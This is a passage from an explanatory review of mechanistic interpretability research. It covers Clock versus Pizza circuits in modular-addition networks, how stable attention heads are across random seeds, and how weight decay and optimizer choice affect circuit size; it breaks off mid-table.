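They also compared the formulas with the Pizza network's scores after isolating one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75%. Isolating a circle also removes its companion, so this test tends to favour the Pizza formula. The result fits what Yip and colleagues found when they looked at part of the output.

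### What moved networks from one to the other

To move gradually between the two designs, Zhong and colleagues mixed each network's attention weights $M$ with a matrix of ones, $J$:

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

They called $\alpha$ the attention rate. Attention works normally at $\alpha = 1$ and is constant at $\alpha = 0$. They trained one-layer transformers with attention rates from 0 to 1 and widths from 32 to 512, and also tried networks with two to four layers.

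Low attention rates gave Pizza networks and high rates gave Clock networks. The change between them was fairly sharp, and it came at a higher attention rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues explain this by the growing capacity of the linear layers, which leaves less of the computation to attention. Following this trend, they trained networks of width 1,024 with normal attention, and after several tries got one with gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and distance irrelevance of 0.156. By their measures it is a Pizza network, even though it could have used attention to multiply.

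These experiments all used the same optimizer, learning rate, weight decay and number of training steps. Training time may matter, because one network with normal attention had a Pizza-like pattern early in training that gradually disappeared. A researcher who had stopped that run early might have labeled the network a Pizza.

The distinction between Clock and Pizza also covers only some of the networks. Zhong and colleagues restricted their main comparison to networks whose number representations formed clear circles. About 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones qualified. The others had representations shaped like lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those for later study.

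### The manifold reply

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes the conclusion that normal and constant attention lead to different algorithms. It studies all the neurons that share a frequency as one group.

They start from a model of a single neuron in the first layer after attention. Before ReLU, its activation is approximately

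$$\cos(wa + \phi^L) + \cos(wb + \phi^R)$$

where $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ are angles that the neuron acquires in training. If a group has 100 neurons, each pair of inputs gives 100 activations, which are the coordinates of one point in a 100-dimensional space. With modulus 59 there are 3,481 pairs, and their points form a shape, or manifold.

The shape depends on the two angles. If they are equal in every neuron, each activation can be rewritten as

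$$(\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\phi$$

All the neurons then depend on the same two quantities, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint, and the points lie on a flat disc. If the two angles vary independently, the neurons depend on $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$ and $\sin wb$ separately, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Under the model, the Clock's circle cannot occur in this layer because it requires products of the two inputs.

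Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the typical Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found a disc in both. In each network, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group's activations. For comparison, they trained a network without attention that receives the two inputs side by side and never has to add them. It formed a torus, with about a quarter of the variation in each of four directions.

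They then checked whether this held in hundreds of trained networks (703 in total according to the main text, but 703 of each design according to an appendix). For each neuron, they recorded the input pair that activated it most, which lies on the line $a = b$ when the two angles are equal. The normal and constant-attention networks had very similar distributions, 0.034 apart on a measure that is zero for identical distributions. Both were at least 0.17 from the side-by-side networks' distribution.

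They also counted the holes in the shapes, using 100 seeds for each design and depth. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops around an enclosed space. Both kinds of transformer mostly had discs in the first layer and moved toward circles in later layers. The side-by-side networks went straight from a torus to a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all these networks compute the same map from a torus to a circle through different intermediate shapes, and that a disc is a flattened torus.

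### One strategy for all of them

An earlier paper by much of the same group, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025), makes the case at a more abstract level. It argues that Clock and Pizza networks both follow an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact Chinese remainder theorem lets people find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that fit the first remainder are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that fit the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists.

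A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split into smaller divisors like this. But a neuron with a given frequency still responds to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. One frequency narrows the answer down only roughly, but adding the scores from several frequencies gives one candidate a clearly higher total than the others.

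They also prove how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network picks $m$ frequencies at random for modulus $n$. With probability at least $\rho$, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $n = 59$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the right side is about 4.6, so five frequencies are enough. A modulus ten times larger needs only seven. Most of the networks that Yip and colleagues trained had three to five main frequencies, which is about what this predicts. But the proof assumes that scores are sums of Clock scores, so it leaves out the Pizza factor.

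McCracken and colleagues tested the idea on networks with one to four layers, over a grid of training settings. In the first layer, simple waves fitted the neurons well in every architecture, and replacing neurons with the fitted waves usually left accuracy unchanged. Fitting the later layers of the transformers also required terms that combine $a$ and $b$, as the Clock algorithm does. With modulus 66, which does have smaller divisors, the networks tended to learn frequencies that divide it exactly.

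They compare the shared strategy to breadth-first search, which programmers can write with different data structures. In this paper, they describe the Clock and Pizza circuits as very different ways of computing the features the strategy needs. This description is compatible with most of what Zhong and colleagues reported.

### What each side has shown

The reply does not overturn the finding of Zhong and colleagues that attention rate and width affect how a network's scores depend on its inputs. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied the two older measures to their own networks, gradient symmetricity still separated networks with normal attention from those with constant attention quite well. The distance between the two groups was 0.775, compared with 0.21 for distance irrelevance. The groups partly overlapped on both measures, so neither reliably labels every network.

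The reply does undermine the idea that the two circuits have nothing in common. Zhong and colleagues defined a Pizza network by the pattern in its scores. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked mainly at the first layer after attention and found the Pizza midpoint there in both designs. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a shorter abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, reports that both designs contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like combinations later in the network. Together with the results of Yip and colleagues, this is good evidence that "Clock" and "Pizza" describe parts of a network better than whole networks.

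The broadest claims in the reply are weaker. A map from a torus to a circle that adds two angles is modular addition written in terms of angles. Any network that places its inputs on circles and gets the right answers must compute it, so agreement at this level is nearly guaranteed. The definition of an approximate coset is also broad, since any neuron that follows a simple wave satisfies it. It was not guaranteed that the neurons would follow such waves, that a few frequencies would be enough, or that both transformers would form discs. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs are an exception to the small number of frequencies. They use about half as many frequencies as the modulus, or 29 for modulus 59, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

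These studies provide less evidence about training recipes than their size suggests. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained the normal-attention networks with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of the constant-attention ones. This would be a serious problem if they had reported a difference between the two types. It is less serious because they reported a similarity, although the settings could have hidden a real difference. Their recipe was also very different from that of Zhong and colleagues, so apart from the two downloaded networks, the survey does not cover the conditions of the original study. McCracken and colleagues did vary learning rate and weight decay, but they judged the results by how well waves fitted the neurons, which cannot show whether weight decay moves a network from Pizza-like to Clock-like scores.

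The old labels are still in use. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes the standard transformer for modular addition as running the Clock algorithm, which is a reasonable description of the model's scores.

The order in which researchers list the data can also create an apparent difference. Earlier work found that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, while addition networks use a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to how the researchers ordered the numbers. With a prime modulus, every nonzero number is a power of one base number, so multiplying numbers amounts to adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, and their product is $3^5$, or 5. When the numbers are listed by exponent, the multiplication networks also use only a few frequencies.

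### Choose the level from the use

A practical rule is to compare networks at the coarsest level of detail at which any two that count as the same would lead to the same decision. Whether normal and constant attention count as the same mechanism then depends on what the finding will be used for.

| Use of the finding | What to compare | Normal and constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a network gives correct answers | Outputs | Same |
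| Explain what kind of solution networks find | Overall strategy | Same: both combine a few frequencies |
| Reuse a tool that relies on how information is arranged | Shape of the representation | Nearly the same in the first layer |
| Predict which inputs fail after compression or added noise | Score formula and gradients | Different on average, with overlap |
| Disable or monitor part of one network | Particular neurons and weights | Different |

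For an engineer who wants to store a network's weights with less precision, Clock and Pizza are different mechanisms, even though both fit the Chinese Remainder strategy. Lower precision adds small errors, and a Pizza network without strong companions will make mistakes first on pairs that are nearly opposite. Someone studying whether networks rediscover known mathematics could treat Clock and Pizza as the same. An auditor who wants to disable a circuit needs to know which units it uses. For that purpose, even the two networks of Sager and colleagues have different mechanisms, because they spread the same algorithm over different numbers of neurons.

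The level of description should also be coarse enough that networks retrained with the same recipe match most of the time. Yip and colleagues found that the main frequencies varied widely over 151 seeds. A team that counts a change of frequency as a change of mechanism will therefore find one after nearly every retraining, even if the recipe stays the same. But the level should be fine enough that the team can describe a network that solves the task and would not match. Otherwise, finding the same mechanism under every recipe shows only that all the networks solve the task.

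Sameness can also be a matter of degree. Sun and Toneva propose a score called congruity. To compare two networks, they make variants of each by altering components that don't affect the behaviour, then test whether a network's internal activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is near 1 when the networks can't be told apart this way and near 0 when they are easy to tell apart.

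Sun and Toneva tested congruity on networks built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They used 100 networks for each of six known procedures. Four procedures sorted the list first, and the other two looked for duplicates without sorting. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the different sorting procedures but only 0.01 between the sorting procedures and the others. A yes-or-no test would have to label the four sorting procedures either the same or different, whereas the congruity score shows that they are partly alike. The score still depends on a choice of level, because Sun and Toneva measure resemblance by how well a linear map converts one network's activations into the other's.

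Whichever level of description a team chooses, it should write it down before comparing recipes. Otherwise it can present the same results as a change of mechanism by switching to a finer description afterwards, or as a universal mechanism by switching to a coarser one.

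## Measure how much models differ when only the seed changes

Suppose a team trains one sorting transformer with weight decay and one without, and finds that their attention heads differ. Weight decay may be the cause, but two transformers trained with the same weight decay and different seeds would also differ. The team can attribute the difference to weight decay only if it is larger than the difference seeds alone produce. To check this, the team needs to train several transformers with different seeds, both with and without weight decay.

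Given some measure of the distance between two networks, the comparison takes three averages. For recipes A and B, let $\bar d_{AA}$ be the average distance between two refits of A, $\bar d_{BB}$ the same for B, and $\bar d_{AB}$ the average distance between a refit of A and a refit of B. The excess

$$\bar d_{AB} - \frac{\bar d_{AA} + \bar d_{BB}}{2}$$

estimates what the change of recipe adds to seed variation. If refits of either recipe are 0.30 apart and networks from different recipes are 0.32 apart, the recipe has hardly mattered at this level of description. If networks from different recipes are 0.45 apart, it has. The team should report all three averages, because a recipe can also make refits more alike or less alike, and the excess may barely register that. The same yardstick works for optimizers, augmentation and training data.

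Researchers have known for years that seed variation can be large. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained small text classifiers with ten seeds each and identified the input words that mattered most to each decision. On average, 40 to 60% of these words differed between seeds. In one example, two sentiment classifiers gave the same correct answer with high confidence but attended to completely different words. The results were similar whether they ranked words by attention, by gradients or by fitting a simpler model around each decision.

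### A stability score for attention heads

Matching parts across refits is awkward because their numbering is arbitrary. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes, so unit 12 in one refit has no special relation to unit 12 in another. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing where heads attend. A head's attention weights on a prompt form a table with one row and one column per token, and the tokens are the same for every refit, so the tables are directly comparable.

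They trained 26 configurations of a GPT-style transformer. Twenty-four of these cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, Adam or AdamW, and the presence or absence of MLPs (the blocks of ordinary neurons that usually follow attention). The other two are GPT-2 small (12 layers, 124 million parameters), one trained with each optimizer. They trained each smaller configuration 50 times and each GPT-2 small configuration 5 times, for a total of 1,210 networks.

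To score the heads of one refit, the anchor $m$, Bali and colleagues follow four steps:

1. They take head $i$ of the anchor and head $j$ from the same layer of another refit $n$, run both networks on one prompt, and compute the cosine similarity of the two attention tables. It is 1 if the tables are identical and 0 if the heads never attend to the same place.
2. They average this similarity over 100 prompts, which gives $\bar s_{ij}^{(m,n)}$.
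3. They keep the highest average among all the heads in that layer of refit $n$. This is the best match for head $i$.
4. They average the best-match scores over all the other refits.

For $N$ refits, the stability of head $i$ is

$$S_i^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m} \max_j \bar s_{ij}^{(m,n)}$$

On a short prompt, two heads that do different jobs can still have a high cosine similarity score. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first token. On a three-token prompt, they agree on the first row, because the first token can only attend to itself, and on the second, because the previous token is the first token. They disagree only on the third row, so their cosine similarity is 2/3. On a prompt of $n$ tokens it is $2/n$, or 0.4 for five tokens and 0.04 for fifty.

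Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more variable interactions among tokens. Short prompts also leave attention heads little room to differ, which probably explains some of the drop. Stability scores are therefore comparable only at similar prompt lengths.

The third step also tends to raise the score, because a layer with more heads offers more chances of a good match and two anchor heads can be matched to the same partner. The score therefore shows whether the other refit contains a head similar to a given one, not whether the two layers divide work among their heads in the same way.

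### Where the refits disagreed

In the model with 8 layers, 8 heads per layer and MLPs, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again toward the last layer. Other deep configurations had a similar dip. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was 40 to 80% of the way through the network. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models.

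A score of 0.70 still means considerable overlap. On a 50-token prompt, a pure previous-token head scores about 0.72 against a head that splits its attention evenly between the previous token and the first one. Middle-layer heads in different refits might therefore overlap in function even if none has an exact counterpart.

The dip may partly reflect how alike the heads within a layer are. When Bali and colleagues compared heads inside a single network, those in the middle layers were the most distinct, while early and late layers contained many similar heads. A head with several near-copies in its layer will have a good match in almost any refit. Subtracting each head's score against a randomly chosen head from the same layer would correct for this, but Bali and colleagues report the two measurements separately.

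Heads could also reappear in a different layer, so Bali and colleagues let each head match any head in the other refit. Scores rose only slightly, and the dip remained. Most heads still matched best with a head in the same layer, although middle-layer heads often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

A small shift in depth matters for some findings. *Start Making Sense(s)* found the key head for interpreting ambiguous words in layer 3 in about half the seeds of the smallest Pythia model and in layer 4 in the rest. Comparing heads only within the same layer could make such a head look unstable when it had only moved by one layer.

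The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more stable than the heads that feed it. Bali and colleagues measured its stability with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among prompts in one network with the pattern in another. The stream's stability could explain how refits with different heads end up with similar outputs. But CKA ignores rotations and overall rescaling of the activations, and the head score does not, so the two scales are not equivalent. The comparison supports the claim that the stream varies less than the heads, but it doesn't show how much less.

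Bali and colleagues also tested whether unstable heads matter. They disabled each head in the anchor and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Within each layer, they correlated this rise with the head's stability. The correlation tended to become more negative with depth, meaning that unstable heads were relatively more important in later layers. If this pattern is real, the heads most worth explaining in circuit research would be the hardest to find again. But the evidence is weak. Bali and colleagues describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, and with only eight heads in a layer, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 in size to be unlikely to arise by chance.

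### Does the AdamW result isolate weight decay?

Networks trained with AdamW had more stable heads than those trained with Adam. The gain was clear in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the attention-only models, but small in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. Perplexity was nearly the same with both optimizers.

The names suggest a comparison between two ways of applying weight decay, but the Adam runs used no decay at all. The configuration files give these settings:

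| Models | Adam runs | AdamW runs | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 and 8 layers | Learning rate 0.0001, no decay | Learning rate 0.0001, decay 0.1 | Weight decay |
| GPT-2 small | Learning rate 0.00005, no decay | Learning rate 0.0001, decay 0.1 | Weight decay and learning rate |

AdamW with its decay set to zero is the same as Adam, so comparing the two isolates the effect of weight decay in the smaller models. Heads were more repeatable with decoupled decay of 0.1 than with no decay. The comparison doesn't establish whether coupled decay would have the same effect, or how the effect varies with the strength of the decay. In GPT-2 small, the AdamW runs also used twice the learning rate, which could explain some or all of the improvement. The GPT-2 small results are also based on five refits per arm instead of fifty.

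A weight decay of 0.1 is substantial here. Each step removes only 0.001% of every weight, but training on 2 billion tokens in batches of five 1,024-token sequences takes about 390,000 steps. Over that many steps, a weight that received no gradient would shrink to about 2% of its starting size.

Bali and colleagues tried AdamW, which adds weight decay, because layers with larger query weights, which help determine what a head looks for, tended to be less stable. The correlation was −0.84 in the 8-layer, 8-head Adam model with MLPs, but only −0.22 in the 16-head version. The correlations of exactly 1 or −1 for the two-layer models are meaningless because any two points lie on a line. AdamW did reduce the size of the heads' outputs, as expected if large weights make heads less stable. But weight decay also changes training in other ways, so smaller weights may not be why the heads became more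 stable.

Seed variation was smaller with weight decay than without it, so a team that measures it only under its baseline recipe may misjudge how much models vary across seeds under the other recipe it is testing.

### Evidence that models agree

An earlier study is much more reassuring. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. Its main example was indirect object identification, in which a model reads text such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Anna".

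The circuit works in three steps. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads pass this information on so that later heads avoid the repeated name. Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

Individual heads gained and lost these functions during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence such as Friday after Thursday, stopped doing so just as a head in another layer started. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady throughout.

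To test whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues disabled all the heads with a given role and measured the damage as a share of the damage from disabling everything that could feed the same step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were stable once the circuit had formed, at above 70% for the final step and generally above 50% for the others. This is good evidence that the roles persist, but other components may also contribute, and the circuits differed slightly between models. For example, the 160-million-parameter model lacked the duplicate-token heads found in larger models. Tigges and colleagues also caution that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

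They studied one family and did not vary the seed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making fifty pretraining runs with the original models. Each seed changes the initial weights, and it also changes the training sequences because the software shuffles documents before packing them together. The runs therefore measure only the combined effect of these two sources of variation.

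Models of the same size had similar accuracy across seeds. Probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech and sentiment, also gave similar results, and the models learned this information at similar points in training.

The models agreed less on individual questions. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

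where $p_o$ is how often two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, that means giving the same answer about 62% of the time. Agreement was higher early in training, at about 0.7, possibly because all the models began with the same wrong default answers.

Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, with sudden spikes in the loss and unusually low final accuracy. A team that picked three of these seeds at random would have a 53% chance of including at least one outlier. Its estimate of seed variation would depend heavily on which seeds it picked, so it should check the training curves for outliers and report results with and without them.

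### The same roles in different heads

These findings are compatible because the researchers compared different things. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues looked for the heads filling a role and measured how much the role mattered, so their result stayed the same if one name mover replaced another. Bali and colleagues compared a head's full attention pattern on varied text, so a head that copies names equally well but attends differently elsewhere would score lower. Two training runs could also divide the same roles differently, with one head doing in the first run what two heads share in the second.

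Neither group tested this explanation directly, since one did not vary seeds and the other did not identify algorithms.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, have since checked part of the indirect-object circuit in five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained identically except for the seed. In each model, they looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer. To test a set, they ran the model on one prompt and replaced those heads' outputs at the last word with their outputs from a prompt in which the other name is repeated. The set was sufficient if the model switched to the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time.

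In every seed, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was sufficient, and no single head was. One head in the pair was always in layer 8, and the other was in layer 10 in four seeds and layer 9 in the fifth. The head numbers differed, as expected, because numbering is arbitrary. So the number of heads that carry the answer and their approximate depth were consistent across seeds, as one would expect from the findings of Tigges and colleagues.

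OpenAI's original GPT-2 small needed three heads, two in layer 8 and one in layer 7. Its best pair succeeded only 46.6% of the time, whereas the best pairs in the five models trained with different seeds succeeded 90.5 to 97.5% of the time. The original model is therefore far outside the variation among seeds. The cause is less certain, because the original had different training data and the five models also rescale attention in each layer, a small difference in architecture. There is also only one original model, so we don't know how much its results would vary if it were retrained.

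The seeds look less alike at a stricter threshold. If a set of heads must succeed more than 95% of the time, three of the five seeds need two heads and the other two need three. One seed model went from needing two heads to three and back during the second half of training. A small drift in the best pair's success rate can change the count, so a team should report that rate along with the number of heads.

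Circuit size can also vary between seeds in much simpler networks. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy, but at the 90% threshold, ten needed two units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

### What more seeds cannot reveal

As with the ten sorting transformers, adding seeds cannot reveal the effect of a training recipe that all the refits share. Fifty more Adam refits would have made Bali and colleagues' estimate of head stability more precise, but only the AdamW runs could show that head stability depended on the recipe.

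This makes the regular timing in Pythia harder to interpret. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads, which continue patterns that occurred earlier in the text, emerged in most models after about 2 billion tokens, around step 1,000. van der Wal and colleagues found that the models' linguistic representations changed fastest around step 2,000 and then stabilized. That peak coincides with the end of warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, and the later slowdown roughly follows the fall in the learning rate.

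The schedule might therefore set the timing, and all fifty runs used the same kind. Van der Wal and colleagues note that other researchers found similar phases in a different type of transformer and in older recurrent networks, which is some evidence against this explanation. A direct test would be to train Pythia models with a longer or shorter warm-up and check whether the heads emerge at a different step.

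## Vary weight decay, dropout and the optimizer

Once a team knows how much its models differ between seeds, it can change the training recipe and check whether the models differ by more than that. Weight decay, dropout and the optimizer are convenient to start with because the team can vary them without changing the architecture, data or objective. They are also easy to change by accident, since two programs can both list "Adam, weight decay 0.001" and still apply the decay differently.

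### Coupled and decoupled decay

For each weight $w$, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square. It moves the weight by $-\eta m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ makes the steps about as large for weights with small gradients as for weights with large gradients.

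Coupled decay goes through this division and decoupled decay does not. If $g$ is the gradient and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay, the two updates are

$$\text{Coupled: } \Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}, \quad \text{with } m \text{ and } v \text{ computed from } g + \lambda w$$

$$\text{Decoupled: } \Delta w = -\eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} + \lambda w\right), \quad \text{with } m \text{ and } v \text{ computed from } g$$

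Suppose two weights both equal 0.1 and $\eta = \lambda = 0.001$, so the decay term $\lambda w$ is 0.0001 for each. The first weight's gradients fluctuate around zero with a typical size of 0.01, so its $\sqrt{v}$ is about 0.01 and coupled decay shrinks it by 0.01% per step. The second weight's gradients are a thousand times smaller, so its $\sqrt{v}$ comes almost entirely from the decay term and is about 0.0001. The second weight therefore takes a full-sized step toward zero and shrinks by about 1% per step, a hundred times faster than the first. Decoupled decay shrinks both weights by 0.0001% per step.

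The example also shows why the same decay value has different effects in the coupled and decoupled forms. Sager and colleagues trained their modular-addition networks with coupled decay of 0.001. When they switched to AdamW and tried 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, only 1 made the network generalize within 20,000 epochs. Plain SGD does not do this division, so the two forms are identical there.

### How decay changes the size of a circuit

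In the same experiments, this detail accounted for a large difference in circuit size. Sager and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to add two numbers from 0 to 30 modulo 31. They trained it on 60% of the 961 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

The equalized training described earlier, which they call credit equalization, changes only the gradients of the first hidden layer. If $g_j$ is the gradient of neuron $j$'s incoming weights and $\bar g$ is the average size of these gradients across the layer, the full-strength version replaces $g_j$ with

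$$\tilde g_j = g_j\,\frac{\bar g}{\lVert g_j \rVert}$$

before Adam sees it. Three neurons with gradients of size 1, 2 and 6 would all end up with size 3, each in its original direction. The data, initial weights, loss, optimizer and hyperparameters stay the same.

To measure how widely the computation spreads, they use the participation ratio, which is the effective number of neurons from earlier divided by the number of neurons $n$:

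$$\text{PR} = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{(a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n)^2}{a_1^2 + a_2^2 + \dots + a_n^2}$$

As before, $a_j$ is the size of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights. Four neurons with sizes (1, 1, 1, 1) give a ratio of $16/16 = 1$. With sizes (2, 2, 0.1, 0.1), the ratio is $17.64/32.08$, or about 0.55, which is equivalent to about 2.2 of the four neurons having equal sizes and the rest having size zero.

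The increase from about 154 to 254 effective neurons, reported earlier, corresponds to a rise in this ratio from 0.60 to 0.99. The ordinary network's ratio had a standard deviation of about 0.02 across three seeds, so the change is far larger than seed variation.

However, the networks seem to share an algorithm. The scores that two ordinary networks with different seeds gave to the possible answers had a correlation of 0.446. Between networks trained by different rules, the correlations were 0.427 to 0.467, so changing the rule added nothing to the differences that seeds already produce. None of the networks resembled a Pizza network on the distance irrelevance measure of Zhong and colleagues. The evidence for a shared algorithm is incomplete, because the periodic (Fourier) formula that was enough to classify every held-out pair accounted for only 57% of the variation in the ordinary network's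 scores and 42% in the equalized one's.

Equalizing the gradients also changes how large each gradient is relative to the decay. To find out which of these matters, Sager and colleagues rescaled the two terms separately, with five seeds per condition:

| Gradient of each neuron | Decay of each neuron | Participation ratio | Nearly unused neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.61 | 84 |
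| Equalized | Unchanged | 0.99 | 0 |
| Unchanged | Weaker where the gradient is small | 0.99 | 0 |
| Equalized | Rescaled by the same factor as the gradient | 0.57 | 92 |

Adjusting the decay alone spread the computation as widely as equalizing the gradients. Equalizing the gradients had no such effect when the decay changed in proportion. So whether a neuron stays in use depends on the ratio of its gradient to its decay, which fits the two-weight example above. The evidence is strong because the second and third rows each differ from the first in only one term, and the fourth differs from the second only in the decay.

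An ordinary hyperparameter sweep would have missed the effect. Sager and colleagues tried three learning rates and two strengths of coupled decay, and the participation ratio stayed between 0.53 and 0.63. A team that ran only this sweep could reasonably conclude that the task requires a circuit of that size. The result changes only with the form of the decay or how it is distributed over the neurons.

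The ratio also depends on when in training it is measured. It was at least 0.997 when the network had just fitted its training data, but had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time test accuracy reached 95%. It barely changed after that, even when training ran for 200,000 passes.

### Circuit size depends on how it is measured

Outgoing weights are an imperfect measure of what a neuron contributes. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights double and its outgoing weights halve, the participation ratio can change while the network's outputs stay the same. Sager and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with two other measures. The ratio rose from 0.34 to 0.81 when they measured each neuron's contribution by its outgoing weights multiplied by its average activation, and from 0.42 to 0.80 when they measured it by the effect of deleting the neuron.

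Pruning gives a less tidy result. They removed neurons one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did least harm, and stopped just before test accuracy fell below 95%:

| Training of a 256-neuron layer | Participation ratio | Neurons left after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Adam with coupled decay | 0.59 | 70 |
| The same, with equalized gradients | 0.99 | 155 |
| AdamW | 0.93 | 77 |

The AdamW network resembles the equalized one in participation ratio but the network trained with coupled decay in the number of neurons it needs. Whether AdamW "produces larger circuits" therefore depends on which measure the researcher uses. The equalized network also started with lower accuracy, so its accuracy could fall less before reaching the threshold. With 2,048 neurons, both Adam networks started at 0.998, and pruning still left more than twice as many neurons in the equalized one (171 against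 73).

A circuit diagram for addition would leave out the nearly unused neurons, although they account for much of what the network can readily learn next. When Sager and colleagues retrained addition networks to subtract, the ordinary network took 640 passes through the data to reach 90% accuracy and the equalized one took 1,540. In a separate run, removing the nearly unused neurons before retraining increased the ordinary network's passes from 652 to 1,204.

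### Comparing optimizers

Sager and colleagues also replaced Adam with eight other optimizers and ran three seeds with each. Seven of them (LARS, RMSProp, LAMB, Adafactor, Lion, Muon and Shampoo) gave participation ratios between 0.47 and 0.61. Nero, which rescales the gradient of each neuron separately, gave 0.99. The networks learned the same Fourier algorithm with all eight optimizers.

Nero's rescaling may not explain its result, because Nero also ran without weight decay and with ten times the learning rate. Two other results suggest that the decay mattered. Lion gives every neuron an update of the same size, and Adam-mini, a variant of Adam, rescales neuron by neuron, yet both left the circuit concentrated. Both used coupled decay, which they rescaled along with the gradient, so the ratio of decay to gradient didn't change. The optimizer comparison alone wouldn't have revealed this.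 A team comparing optimizers should give them the same form of decay where it can, and otherwise say that it changed both the optimizer and the decay.

Changing the optimizer can also change what a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimizer that developers have adopted because it trains faster. Muon adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that the update has about equal strength in all its independent directions. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, SGD learns the patterns in the data one at a time, strongest first, while a simplified Muon learns them all at once.

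In one experiment, small convolutional networks learned to classify handwritten digits from images with one added bright pixel, whose position indicated the correct digit. The networks could use either the digit's shape or the pixel. In the test images, the pixel pointed to a different digit, to show which cue each network relied on. Although both had seen the same training images, the network trained with SGD followed the digit more often, and the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. Someone studying the internals of the Muon network would probably have found a pixel detector and might have attributed it to the dataset.

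When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, however, SGD began to rely on it more heavily and Muon did better. The optimizer's effect depended on the data, so a comparison on one dataset is not enough to conclude that Muon always favours shortcuts or to rank optimizers in general.

In another of their experiments, a network learned to translate four numbers between seven input formats and seven output formats, but was trained on only some of the pairings. With SGD, it learned a shared representation and translated the unseen pairings correctly. With the simplified Muon, it fitted the training pairings perfectly but failed on the others. These are toy networks, but changing the optimizer produced a different algorithm here and only a different circuit in modular addition. A team that switches optimizers can't assume which kind of change it will get.

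### Larger models and AdamW

Most current language models use AdamW, so it matters how much of the addition result holds with that optimizer. In the small addition network, AdamW already gave a participation ratio of 0.91, and equalizing the gradients raised it only to 0.96.

Sager and colleagues then trained a language model with 30 million parameters on simple children's stories. They counted the neurons in its MLP blocks whose outgoing weights were less than a tenth of the average for the block:

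| Training | Nearly unused neurons | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
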